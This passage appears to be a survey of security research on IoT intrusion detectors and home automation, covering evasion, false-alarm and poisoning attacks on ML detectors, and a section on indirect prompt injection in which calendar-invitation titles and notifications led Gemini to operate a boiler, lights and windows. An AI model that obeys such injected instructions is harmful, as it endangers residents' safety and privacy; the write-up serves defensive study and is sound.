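In one of the earlier evasion studies on IoT traffic, Papadopoulos and colleagues used Bot-IoT, a dataset of more than 72 million records of normal and botnet traffic. They flipped training labels for a support vector machine and, in a separate white-box attack, used the fast gradient sign method to alter inputs to neural networks. They concluded that an attacker had a significant chance of manipulating or evading detection. However, they altered the features directly, so they did not establish whether an outsider could produce the same features with real traffic.

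In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) tried to set more realistic limits on the attacker. Their detectors use 13 features per flow, and the attacker can directly control only three: the flow's duration, its number of outgoing packets and its number of outgoing bytes. Changing these also changes the total counts and rates, but the server's replies, the protocol and the ports stay the same.

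The attacker cannot query the real detector, so it trains a substitute on similar traffic. It then moves each attack flow towards the average harmless flow in up to ten steps. At step t, the altered flow is

$$x_t = \text{Project}\left[x_0 + c\,t\,(m - x_0)\right]$$

Here x₀ is the original flow, m is the average harmless flow and c is a small constant. The projection returns any impossible value to its permitted range. Suppose the attack flow lasts 0.5 seconds and the average harmless flow lasts 4.5 seconds. If c is 0.05, the first step adds 0.2 seconds. At each step the attacker tries the seven combinations of the three features in turn and stops at the first one that fools the substitute, which keeps the changes small. Many flows needed only one step.

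Debicha and colleagues tested the attack on Bot-IoT and on ToN-IoT, which also includes industrial devices. All four types of model they used scored above 90% on unaltered traffic. For one model, XGBoost, the attack cut detection of flooding attacks from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. All four models detected more than 90% of backdoor traffic before the attack and less than 10% afterwards. Other attacks were harder to disguise, and on average the models still detected between 49% and 64% of the altered flows. The type of model the attacker had trained as a substitute made only a modest difference.

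These figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. Debicha and colleagues split each dataset evenly between the defender and the attacker. Their attacker is supposed to build a similar network and record its traffic, but in the test it got correctly labelled traffic from the defender's own network.

The effect of the alterations on the attacks themselves is also uncertain, because Debicha and colleagues altered recorded flows and did not report running the altered attacks against a target. The average change in duration was at most about a second, but adding a second to a half-second flood cuts its rate by two thirds and may make it harmless. The delay may have almost no effect on attacks that depend less on speed, such as a backdoor.

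### Harmless messages that raise alarms

An attacker can also make a detector less useful by causing false alarms. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) tested this with MQTT, a protocol many industrial devices use to report readings. A device publishes each message under a named topic, and a server forwards it to every subscriber of that topic.

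The attacker in this study has captured one sensor. The sensor continues to publish relevant readings, but it pads the topic name and the reading with spaces. The messages obey the protocol and the server's access rules, so the server accepts them. The padding changes the length of each message and several other fields that depend on it. The attacker does not need to know the detector's model or features.

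Ahsan and Liu sent about 83,000 padded messages in a laboratory and ran the recorded traffic through four published neural-network detectors. All four had correctly classified the original MQTT messages in their dataset, Edge-IIoTset. One flagged 80.19% of the padded messages as attacks, with more than 90% confidence in 95% of its errors, and the other three flagged 100%. Even a detector with no MQTT features failed, because the padding also changes values in TCP, the protocol that carries the messages.

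The padded messages lay about five times as far from the original MQTT messages as real attacks did, so the models had no similar examples in their training data. Message length influenced the first detector's errors most. The TCP checksum also influenced them, but it is a code for detecting transmission errors and reveals almost nothing about whether a message is harmful. A detector that relies on it has probably learned a coincidental pattern in its training data.

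Padding may not explain every false alarm, because the laboratory used different computers from the network that supplied the training data. Sending ordinary messages through the same laboratory network would show how many false alarms come from the change of network alone. The test covered only unencrypted messages, because encryption changes the packet structure that these detectors rely on.

To estimate the effect on a security team, Ahsan and Liu simulated analysts who can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receive 115 to 119. They report that false alarms increased the waiting time of genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day, but they call this time cumulative in one passage and an average in another. If it is cumulative, false alarms delayed each of the more than 2,000 genuine alerts by an average of about three seconds.

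The attack would be serious if the false alerts pushed the total above what the team can investigate. If the team can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receives 115 genuine ones, an attacker who adds 10 false ones creates a backlog that grows by five an hour. After a day, the backlog is 120 alerts and a new one waits an hour. The delay keeps growing until the attacker stops or the team finds the captured sensor. Grouping repeated alerts from the same device would help, although an attacker with many devices could spread the messages among them.

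### Poisoned training data

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared how four kinds of model respond to poisoning. They used three datasets: Edge-IIoTset, CICIoT2023, which covers 105 devices and 33 attack types, and N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from devices infected with two botnets. They corrupted the training data in four ways and retrained each model on the result:

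| Poisoning method | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Flipping labels | Accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest losses in logistic regression and the neural network |
| Adding extreme values | Logistic regression and the neural network lost precision and missed more attacks on CICIoT2023 |
| Making malicious records resemble harmless ones | Large losses for the same two models on CICIoT2023, little effect on the other datasets |
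| Adding artificial outliers | Moderate losses for logistic regression on CICIoT2023, little effect on most other models |

Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, held up best. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different sample of the data and the trees vote, so a false record affects some trees more than others. Logistic regression fits a single flat boundary to all the records, and enough false ones can tilt it.

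Wulnye and colleagues do not state what share of the records they corrupted, so their results rank the models under the same corruption but do not show how much access an attacker would need. The ranking may also depend on how a detector trains. In the *Online AutoML* experiments, combining decision trees was not enough to protect a detector that kept learning from false labels.

Accuracy can also hide poor performance before any poisoning. On the unpoisoned CICIoT2023 data, the random forest was 99.29% accurate, but its F1 score was only 74.24%. This score combines the share of attacks a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. A model can be accurate overall and still do badly on rare attack types, and poisoning aimed at those types might hardly change its accuracy.

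### What defences gain and cost

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* is the broadest comparison of defences, covering fifteen detectors and eight evasion methods on a mixture of IoT and conventional traffic. The study generated altered inputs by attacking one neural network, then tested whether they also fooled the other models. When altered records were included, the share of all malicious records detected fell from 98% to 87% for light gradient boosting and from 97% to 65% for a random forest, though both methods use decision trees. Random forests, which resisted poisoning well, were therefore among the weaker models against evasion.

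| Defence | Altered attacks that passed as harmless |
|---|---|
| None | 56% on average |
| Combining several ordinary models | 52–60% |
| Adversarial training | 25% on average |
| Adversarial training of a combined model | 3% |

The study's abstract gives 41% for undefended models, but 56% agrees better with the detection rates in its detailed results. Combining ordinary models barely helped because they shared the same weaknesses. How well adversarial training worked depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method to 3%, but a method that estimates gradients from queries still succeeded 44% of the time. Against another method, though, combining ordinary models worked better than adversarial training, with 9% of attacks succeeding compared with 39%.

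The 3% result is impressive, but the study trained and tested the defence on the same eight attack methods. An attacker using a different method might do much better. The study also altered features directly, without checking whether real traffic could produce the altered values.

Adversarial training can also work for detectors that keep learning. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained five such detectors on a public IoT traffic dataset. Each detector learned from each record and then from an altered copy of it. This raised one detector's accuracy under attack from 83.4% to 98.5%, while its accuracy on unaltered records fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. After this training, all five detectors were at least 93.3% accurate under attack.

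The attack in this study was weak, however. It shifted one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and discarded any shift that did not change the detector's classification by itself, so it could not combine several small shifts. Nwokoye and colleagues also measured the final accuracies on records the detectors had already learned from. While the detectors were still learning, the two best adversarially trained ones were less accurate and less stable than their ordinary versions. An operator would experience this loss of accuracy and stability while the detector is in use, but the final accuracies do not show it.

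Ahsan and Liu found a different drawback when they retrained their first detector on padded messages. It learned to accept them all, and its overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. But the share of one kind of database attack that it identified fell from 92% to 19%, and the share of port scans fell from 51% to zero. It identified 89% of password attacks, up from 14%, but more than half of its password alerts were now wrong.

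The retrained detector must still have flagged most of the database attacks and port scans, though under the wrong names, because almost everything it classified as harmless was harmless. The warehouse's operator would still receive an alert, but the wrong name could lead the analyst to look for the wrong problem. Another of the four detectors, which used only 18 features, performed much worse. Its accuracy fell to about 52% even when Ahsan and Liu added only a few padded messages to its training data.

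Instead of retraining the detector, Debicha and colleagues placed a filter in front of it. The filter has 13 small models, each of which examines one feature for signs of tampering. It gives more weight to the models that did best in earlier tests and combines their verdicts. With the better of two ways of combining them, detection of altered traffic improved as follows:

| Detector | Without filter | With filter |
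|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

More than a quarter of the altered attacks still got through, even though the filter had been trained on examples of the same attack. Each decision took about 2.3 times as long as with a single classifier, a delay Debicha and colleagues consider acceptable for real-time use. They do not report how often the filter mistakes ordinary traffic for altered traffic. At a busy gateway, even rare mistakes would add many false alarms.

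### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that such results say little about real networks. They accept that evasion is possible, but they contend that attackers would rarely meet all the conditions it requires. Several of these conditions can be checked against the other studies from 2026.

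An outside attacker can change packets but not which features the detector computes from them, and usually does not know what those features are. This is a strong objection to much of the literature, including the comparison of fifteen detectors. It is a weaker objection to Debicha and colleagues' attack, which uses only duration, packet count and byte count. Most flow detectors use these features or others derived from them, so an attacker has a good chance of guessing correctly. A designer could choose features that are hard for attackers to change, as elShehaby and Matrawy propose, but might have to give up useful information.

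Ahsan and Liu's attack worked with real packets and required no guess about features. But it caused false alarms, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy's argument concerns evasion. To evade detection, an attacker has to make traffic look ordinary in every way that matters, which is a stricter requirement than making it look unusual in some way to cause a false alarm.

elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that detectors report to the security team and not to outsiders, so an attacker cannot submit trial inputs and observe the verdicts. Debicha and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem by using a substitute model, but it then needs suitable training data. elShehaby and Matrawy criticise an earlier attack from the same research group for giving the attacker half of the target's dataset, and the 2026 study does the same. A more convincing test would train the substitute on traffic from a different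 network. Until somebody runs that test on IoT traffic, this objection largely stands.

Attacks must also still work after they are altered. elShehaby and Matrawy observe that researchers seldom verify this, and Debicha and colleagues' study leaves doubt about whether its altered attacks would work. Ahsan and Liu's padded messages only had to be valid, and the server's acknowledgements confirmed that they were.

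The last obstacle is retraining. By the time an attacker has studied a detector and prepared an attack, its operator may have updated it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with general network traffic recorded in 2018, not IoT traffic. They retrained three detectors each day on a sample of all the data so far. The attacker knew a detector's weights on the first day and used this knowledge on that day and on each of the next two. For one of the three attack methods, projected gradient descent, the detectors caught these shares of the malicious traffic:

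| Detector | Before attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The convolutional network's main problem was false alarms. The researchers also altered harmless traffic, and on the first day only 55% of this network's alerts were correct, down from more than 99% before the attack.

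Retraining weakened the attack, but the neural network still missed 10–14% of malicious traffic. The support vector machine's scores returned to exactly their pre-attack values, which is surprising because Debicha and colleagues found that altered traffic often fools models of entirely different types. Three days of one dataset are too few to show whether such a recovery is typical.

The attacker in this test also kept using old knowledge. One who regularly retrained a substitute model on recent traffic might keep up with the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, such as random padding, which do not depend on the model's weights. They consider blind changes the most practical form of evasion, but an unreliable one that can even make an attack easier to detect. Nwokoye and colleagues' results do not show whether retraining would protect detectors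 of IoT traffic, because their detectors stopped learning before the attack began. Retraining on live traffic also gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data.

### How attackers evade signatures

Some of these obstacles are much lower for an attacker trying to evade signature rules. Many signature lists are public, so the attacker can run the same detector privately and try variations of an attack until one raises no alert.

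Ptacek and Newsham described a more general weakness in 1998 in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. A signature detector must infer what the target computer will receive, but the two may interpret the same packets differently. Suppose two pieces of a message overlap and contain different text in the overlap. If the detector keeps the first version and the target keeps the second, the detector searches a message that the target never processes. An attacker can also add packets that the detector accepts and the target ignores, which breaks up the pattern in the detector's copy. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial detectors and found all of them vulnerable.

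Engineers have since added settings that make detectors such as Suricata reassemble packets as a particular operating system would. To use these settings, the operator has to know which operating system each device runs, which may be difficult in a building with hundreds of cheap devices from different makers.

Written rules for computer logs have a similar problem. Many companies collect events from their computers in a central security information and event management (SIEM) system and search them with expert-written rules. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) analysed a widely used set of these rules and found that attackers could easily evade almost half of them. For example, a rule may look for one spelling of a command when the computer accepts several. These rules concern office computers rather than IoT traffic, but the finding shows that readable rules can also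 have large blind spots.

Signatures and flow models are often sensitive to different changes. A delay that fools a flow model leaves the packets' contents intact, so a signature that searches those contents will still match. Splitting a message into overlapping pieces may defeat the signature, but it also changes the packet and byte counts that a flow model uses, which could make the model more or less likely to flag the traffic. Running both kinds of altered traffic through both detectors would measure how their sensitivities differ.

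Ahsan and Liu argue that signatures are much safer than models against false alarms, because a slightly altered harmless message is unlikely to match a precise pattern. This is plausible for messages padded with spaces, but they did not measure it. An attacker who has read a signature could also trigger a false alarm by copying its pattern into a harmless message.

### aRGus against Suricata

In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Isidoro Román (2026) ran his learned system, aRGus, and a signature detector on the same recorded attack. aRGus is for organisations such as small hospitals and schools, and it should run on hardware that costs $150 to $200. It computes 28 features per flow and combines a hand-written fast detector with a random forest.

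The recording contains traffic that researchers captured from the Neris botnet in 2011. Suricata raised no alerts, even with 50,010 current signatures, including 475 for botnets. Isidoro Román also ran Suricata directly on the recorded file, in case replaying the traffic had caused the failure, and it again found nothing. aRGus detected all 646 malicious flows in a selected part of the recording and wrongly flagged 2 of 12,077 harmless ones.

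The large security gap in favour of learning may partly reflect the age of the botnet, Neris, which dates from 2011. The people who maintain signature lists remove old entries as they add new ones, so a current list may no longer cover Neris, though a list from 2011 might have detected it easily. For this reason, Isidoro Román says the result is not a failure of Suricata. The botnet's operators also had no reason to disguise their traffic from aRGus, which did not exist yet, so the test measured detection of an unprepared attacker.

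Learning may also have contributed little to the result. In a later analysis, Isidoro Román compared each system's output with the labels for the whole botnet recording. The random forest gave the botnet's flows an average score of only 0.0745, and the hand-written fast detector made the detections. The aRGus output covered 0.2% of the distinct botnet connections, while Suricata produced notices about unusual protocol behaviour for 1.5%. Those notices did not identify the botnet, but the results of this comparison are very different from those on the selected flows.

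According to Isidoro Román, the random forest helps mainly by reducing false alarms. In another recording of harmless traffic, the fast detector alone flagged 2,517 flows, and adding the random forest cut this to 5. It is unclear how, because aRGus is supposed to use the higher of the two scores, which could add alarms but not remove them.

Another of his tests shows that a learned detector can also be out of date. He trained a different model on three days of traffic from 2017. On held-out traffic from those days, it found 98.2% of attacks, and 99.5% of its alerts were correct. A fourth day contained types of flooding attack that were missing from the training data, much as Neris was probably missing from Suricata's signatures. On that day, no alert threshold let the model find at least 95% of attacks while keeping at least 99% of its alerts correct.

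### Signatures and models together

A network can run both a learned detector and signature rules, so an attacker has to evade both. But if either one can raise an alert, the operator receives false alarms from both.

Uetz and colleagues used machine learning to detect attacks that written rules miss. Their system, AMIDES, compares each event with the existing rules and with known harmless events to find those that resemble an attack in a rule without quite matching it. In a test with four weeks of events from a large company and more than 500 handmade evasions, it detected most of the evasions with no false alerts. An attacker who knew about AMIDES could try to make an attack resemble the rules less, but would have fewer variations to choose from.

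Signatures can also determine which files a model trains on. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware Detection* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on a full set of files with a system that combines signatures and a model. In the combined system, signatures check every file first and the model trains only on those they don't flag, so training can focus on the cases that signatures miss. This system was more robust to files altered to evade detection and to changes in malware over time.

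The drawback of combining signatures with a model was a minimum false positive rate. An operator can usually reduce a model's false alarms by raising its threshold, but this does not affect alerts from signatures. If signatures wrongly flag one in every 10,000 harmless items, the combined system's false positive rate cannot fall below that. For a gateway with a million connections a day, the minimum would be about 100 false alarms a day. Ponte and colleagues attribute this minimum to a poor choice of signatures, so choosing them more carefully could lower it.

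Their experiments used Windows program files. An attacker can often add unused data to such a file without affecting how it runs, but extra packets or delays can weaken a network attack. The benefit for IoT traffic could therefore be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require training a flow model only on traffic that signatures had let through, then attacking the combined system by changing both the timing and contents of the traffic.

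## Language-model assistants and fixed home automation rules

Home automation turns requests and sensor readings into actions by appliances. A fixed rule does this with a trigger, an action and sometimes a condition. In "if motion after dark, turn on the light", motion is the trigger, darkness is the condition and turning on the light is the action. According to *SAFECHAIN* (2019), users of IFTTT, a service that connects devices and websites, had created more than 19 million such rules by 2015, and the service ran them 600 million times a month, or about once a day per rule on average.

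A language-model assistant can handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for. If a user says that the sun is too bright in the living room, Google's Gemini phone app can close the blinds. The assistant's software gives a language model the request, a list of functions it may call and any text it has looked up, such as emails or calendar entries. The model outputs either a reply or a function call. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may then call another function.

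### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the designer's instructions, the user's request and outside text as one stream. Labels may mark where each part begins, but the model learned how to treat them from examples, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore an instruction in the wrong part. In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts instructions that conflict with the designer's or the user's. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces these attacks to the lack of strict isolation between the system's own instructions and inputs from users or the surroundings.

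A prompt injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a message or document and the user is the victim. This is a kind of evasion attack, but the attacker writes ordinary sentences and does not have to calculate small changes to the input. Authentication barely helps, because a hostile email can really come from the sender it names.

A fixed rule can also take text as input, for example to check whether a message contains a certain word. But it only compares the text with a pattern, so no wording can make it do anything except the action written into it.

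### A calendar invitation that turned on a boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Gemini turn on a boiler, switch lights and open windows in an apartment. Gemini had a main model, called the orchestrator, and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Google designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its working text private.

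The attacker used the title of an invitation to instruct the model to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as "thanks", and then operate the appliance. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned their titles, including this one, to the orchestrator. After the user replied, the orchestrator itself called the home agent, so the ban on agents starting one another did not prevent the attack.

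The attacker needed the victim's email address but no special equipment or access to the model. The invitation also had to reach the calendar, and some users' settings block invitations from unknown senders. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default settings, and that the attacker might be someone the victim knows, such as a coworker or a former friend.

The study covers 14 scenarios, including operating appliances, deleting calendar events, starting a video call that shows the user, and leaking the subjects of emails. Nassi and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on their own accounts and give no success rates. For disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier attack, and they describe a self-spreading email worm only as something attackers could build.

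They rated each scenario's impact in four ways:

| Action | Operational | Financial | Safety | Privacy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Minor | Negligible | Severe | Critical | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Switching lights | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |

Opening a window has a minor operational impact because the user can easily close it again. However, an open window could let in a burglar, which makes the safety impact severe, and could let someone photograph the user at home, which makes the privacy impact critical. The overall risk is higher than the operational impact alone because it combines the worst of the four impacts with the likelihood of an attack.

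Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. The scores in the study's text average 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". If any one factor scored a point lower, the risk from open windows would fall to "very high", while the boiler and lights would stay at "high". Nassi and colleagues put the share of threats with high to critical risk at 73%, but 10 of the 14 threats they list, or 71%, are in that range.

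A single rating for each action also hides differences between homes. Ma and colleagues point out that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the physical state of the surroundings. An open window on the ground floor of an empty house is much riskier than one on the tenth floor.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the scenarios theoretical but said it had sped up work on defences and deployed them before the study came out. It added stricter handling of web links, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and confirmation requests for risky operations, including device control. It also reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests.

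Nassi and colleagues estimate that a similar set of defences would lower the risk to medium for open windows and to low for the boiler and lights. These estimates are not test results, and they assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful processors, advanced AI skills, months of work and detailed knowledge of the defences.

A later attack showed that this assumption could be too optimistic, at least for the defences Google had deployed by then. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, the security firm SafeBreach hid instructions in messaging-app notifications and again reached home devices through Gemini. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google fixed the problem in mid-November by improving its classifiers. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

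### Sounds and scenes that resemble commands

Many newer assistants also accept sound and images, so an attacker can deliver instructions without sending a message. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who changes only a recording or audio stream, not the user's request. For example, a participant in an online meeting could hide instructions in their own audio.

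*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) extends this to instructions that a third party adds to the sound around the user. It tests ten attack methods in eight scenarios. Some use sounds people cannot hear, some use speech they can barely understand, and others rely on confusing meanings. It notes that AudioHijack, an earlier attack with imperceptible sounds, was a white-box attack, so it could be much harder for an outsider to carry out.

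An assistant can also mistake harmless speech or text for a command. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and filmed scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of the 17 clips, the assistant should not act, because people are talking to each other, a phrase appears on a screen, or someone does a yoga pose that resembles a fall. In the other three, it should act, twice on a clear command and once because someone has fallen.

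Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text. Each could carry out an action, block it or ask the user. The baseline was conventional detectors that respond to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen.

| Set-up | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Needed actions completed, out of 3 | Questions to the user, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
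| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Audio-visual model with scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Audio-visual model with speech transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Vote among three answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three models with different roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
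| One model judging two others' decisions | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The models rarely took a wrong action, but they also missed almost every action they should have taken. The three models with different roles blocked every action, which made them right in 14 of 17 clips (82%). This was the highest accuracy in the test, but a system that never acts would score the same. None of the nine model set-ups raised the alarm for the real fall.

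Asking the user is a reasonable response to an unclear command about a light, though the table counts it as a failure to act. It is much less useful after a fall, when the person may be unable to answer. The audio-visual model's questions also did not show consistent caution. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one version of the test five times with different random choices, the model's decision changed for 16 of the 17 clips.

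The comparison with conventional detectors is weak evidence about the security gap. Zhang and colleagues noted what a detector would do in each scene instead of running any, and every scene contained something that would set one off. Real detectors would miss some of these cues, and an ordinary day at home contains many hours with no such cue. The model results are also uncertain because there were so few clips. A model that acts wrongly in 19% of such scenes would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 14 clips.

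Most of the test also concerns reliability. Only three of the 14 scenes involve commands from a television or screen, and nobody designed those commands to defeat a particular model. A model that ignores an ordinary television programme may still follow a sound that an attacker has optimised for it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining detectors with models, since the vision model was right in 13 clips and the detectors were right in three of the other four. A system that always chose the correct one would get 16 of 17 right, but they did not build one. For falls, they propose using a motion sensor or radar to detect a possible fall and then a model to filter out false alarms. The model could still suppress a real alarm, as all nine set-ups would have done here. The vision model also needed about 60 GB of graphics memory and 4.9 to 8.6 seconds per decision, so a household could not easily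 keep it running on its own equipment.

McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reports that a June 2026 update made Google's Gemini assistant better at filtering background speech and accidental wake words. Google presented these changes as preventing accidental activations, so they may not stop a sound designed to activate the assistant.

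### What assistants may do in the home

Google's Gemini phone app can control lights, outlets, thermostats, heaters, fans, blinds and many other devices. It cannot unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN. For actions it does not support, it sends the user to the Google Home app. Google warns users not to rely on Gemini for anything that could cause injury if it failed to start or stop.

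These limits protect the front door, but the assistant can still control the heating and lights, as it could in the 2025 attack. For these devices, security depends more on detecting the injection or asking the user. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes several current defences. Classifiers scan outside text before it reaches the model that plans the task. Before a consequential action on a website or connected tool, a separate agent compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the proposed action, and it should ask for confirmation if the action has a high impact. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection. Its examples concern websites, files and accounts, so it is also unclear whether turning on a heater would count as high-impact.

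Other companies also treat locks differently from lights. Nuki, which makes smart locks, tells customers that Google Home has not supported voice commands for Nuki locks since the switch to Gemini, because of the PIN requirement. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands* describes a four-digit PIN for unlocking doors, opening garages and disarming alarms through Amazon's Alexa. Users have to turn these commands on before they can use them.

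A PIN stops injected text that does not contain it, even if the model follows the text's instructions. It protects less if the assistant can find the PIN in a saved note or a visitor hears the user say it.

### Triggering and suppressing fixed rules

An attacker can't use language to change what a fixed rule does, but can still trigger it. *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (2018) gives the example of a rule that turns on the lights in a user's house when someone tags the user on Twitter. Anyone with a Twitter account could turn on those lights without the rule malfunctioning.

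Faking a physical event may be just as easy, as with the heater held against the warehouse sensor. An attacker can also suppress a rule. For example, shining a lamp on a light sensor after dark can stop the motion rule from turning on the light. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which an attacker disables a camera's motion detection and so prevents a rule from sending an alert and recording video.

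Rules can also leak information. In another example from *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy*, a rule records in a public file that the door is unlocked. A burglar who finds the file can learn this without faking anything.

### Unsafe chains of rules

Rules that are safe separately can be unsafe together, because one rule's action may trigger another. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes a user who turns on the television remotely so that a live show is on when they get home. A second rule opens a window when the television comes on, so the window opens while the house is empty.

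The first rule can set off the second when

$$A_1 \mapsto T_2 \quad\text{and}\quad C_1 \cap C_2 \neq \varnothing$$

Here A₁ is the first rule's action and T₂ is the second rule's trigger. The first part means that A₁ causes T₂. The second means that the rules' conditions, C₁ and C₂, can both hold at once. If C₁ required the house to be empty and C₂ required someone to be at home, the chain could not occur.

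When one rule sets off another, an attacker who can trigger the first can also trigger the second. Suppose the household with the Twitter rule has another rule that turns off the burglar alarm when the lights come on, since lights suggest that someone is home. A stranger could then disarm the alarm by posting a tweet.

The number of possible connections between rules grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 90 ordered pairs in which one rule might trigger the other, and 30 rules form 870. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to check them, and *TAPInspector* (2021) notes that most users may not realise that rules from separately developed apps interact.

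Some connections between rules are also hard to find by reading them, because the rules affect each other through the physical environment. *TAPFixer* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat and a temperature sensor, which both depend on room temperature. A rule that turns on a heater could therefore trigger another that opens a window when the room gets warm, even though neither rule mentions the other's device.

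Delays create further problems. Suppose one rule turns a heater on, then off after 30 minutes. If a child's bedroom gets cold 20 minutes in and triggers a second rule to turn the heater on, the first rule still turns it off ten minutes later. *TAPInspector* argues that earlier checks missed such cases because they assumed that rules run one at a time and take effect at once. It accounts for delays and simultaneous rules, and defines nine new types of unsafe interaction.

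These interactions follow from written conditions, unlike the behaviour of a language model, so software can search for them before anyone installs the rules. *SAFECHAIN* and *TAPInspector* both use model checking, which explores the states that a set of rules can reach and looks for unsafe ones. The results are only as accurate as the description of the home and the definition of what counts as unsafe.

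It is easy to make a mistake when writing a safety policy. Li and colleagues checked a simulated home with seven devices against ten safety policies, using language models to imitate the residents' decisions. The written description of one policy requires the humidifier to be on when humidity is above a threshold, but the policy's formula requires it to be on when humidity is below a minimum. Another policy requires the humidifier to be off when humidity is too high. The wording is probably a slip, but a household that copied it into a rule would humidify a room that was already damp.

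### What the attacker can choose

If a rule turns on the lights when a user is tagged on Twitter, an attacker who tags the user can do that and set off any rules triggered by the lights, but cannot choose any other action. A rule also fixes the details of its action. If it sets the heating to 21 °C, faking its trigger at the wrong time wastes energy but cannot set the heating to 30 °C.

An attacker who controls an assistant's output can choose any function the assistant may call, along with its settings, order and timing. In the Gemini study, an attacker could use the same method to open windows, turn on a boiler or start a video call by changing only the written instruction. The home did not need an existing rule linking calendar invitations to the boiler. Confirmation requests and PINs limit the attacker's choice, but the attacker can still try any function they do not cover.

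A fixed rule can nevertheless let an attacker do something more dangerous than an assistant would. The lock maker Schlage (2023) states that Alexa routines, which are fixed sequences of actions, can include unlocking a door. If a routine unlocks the door when a sensor detects someone, a burglar who can fake the sensor's reading can get in. An attacker who controls the Gemini phone app cannot do this directly, because the app does not unlock doors.

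An assistant can also be connected to fixed rules. The Android version of the Gemini app can start routines, so injected text might trigger actions that a user wrote for another purpose. Google limits this by having Gemini skip any routine step it does not support. But the assistant's permission to control the home also covers devices added later. If the household adds a heater, someone who controls the assistant can operate it too, whereas an existing rule that turns on a hall light is unaffected.

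## Checking learned components and limiting what they can do

The designer of a fixed rule knows every action the rule can trigger, because someone wrote each one down. Engineers can get a similar assurance about a learned component by proving that the model will never choose certain actions, or by putting fixed code between the model and the device to block those actions.

### Bounds through a network

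A verifier can't try every input, but it can use interval bound propagation to calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit of a network could produce for a whole range of inputs.

Suppose a congestion controller has a single neuron with two inputs, the queuing delay d, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of packets lost, l. The neuron computes

$$h = \max(0,\; 2d - l - 0.5)$$

and the controller changes its window by 6 − 10h packets. The designer wants to rule out any increase when the delay is at least 0.75 and the loss is at most 20%. Within this range, h is lowest when d = 0.75 and l = 0.2, which gives 0.8, and highest when d = 1 and l = 0, which gives 1.5. The window therefore shrinks by between 2 and 9 packets. No input in the range can make the controller increase it, including inputs that nobody has tested.

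If the designer extended the range down to a delay of 0.5, the lowest value of h would be 0.3 and the window could grow by 3 packets. This would be a real violation, and the verifier could report the input that causes it.

In larger networks, the bounds can also be too wide to prove a claim that is true. Suppose two neurons both output the delay d, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two outputs as independent, so for delays from 0.75 to 1 it gives a range of −0.25 to 0.25. Splitting the delays into five equal slices and bounding each one separately narrows the range to between −0.05 and 0.05, but takes five times as much computation.

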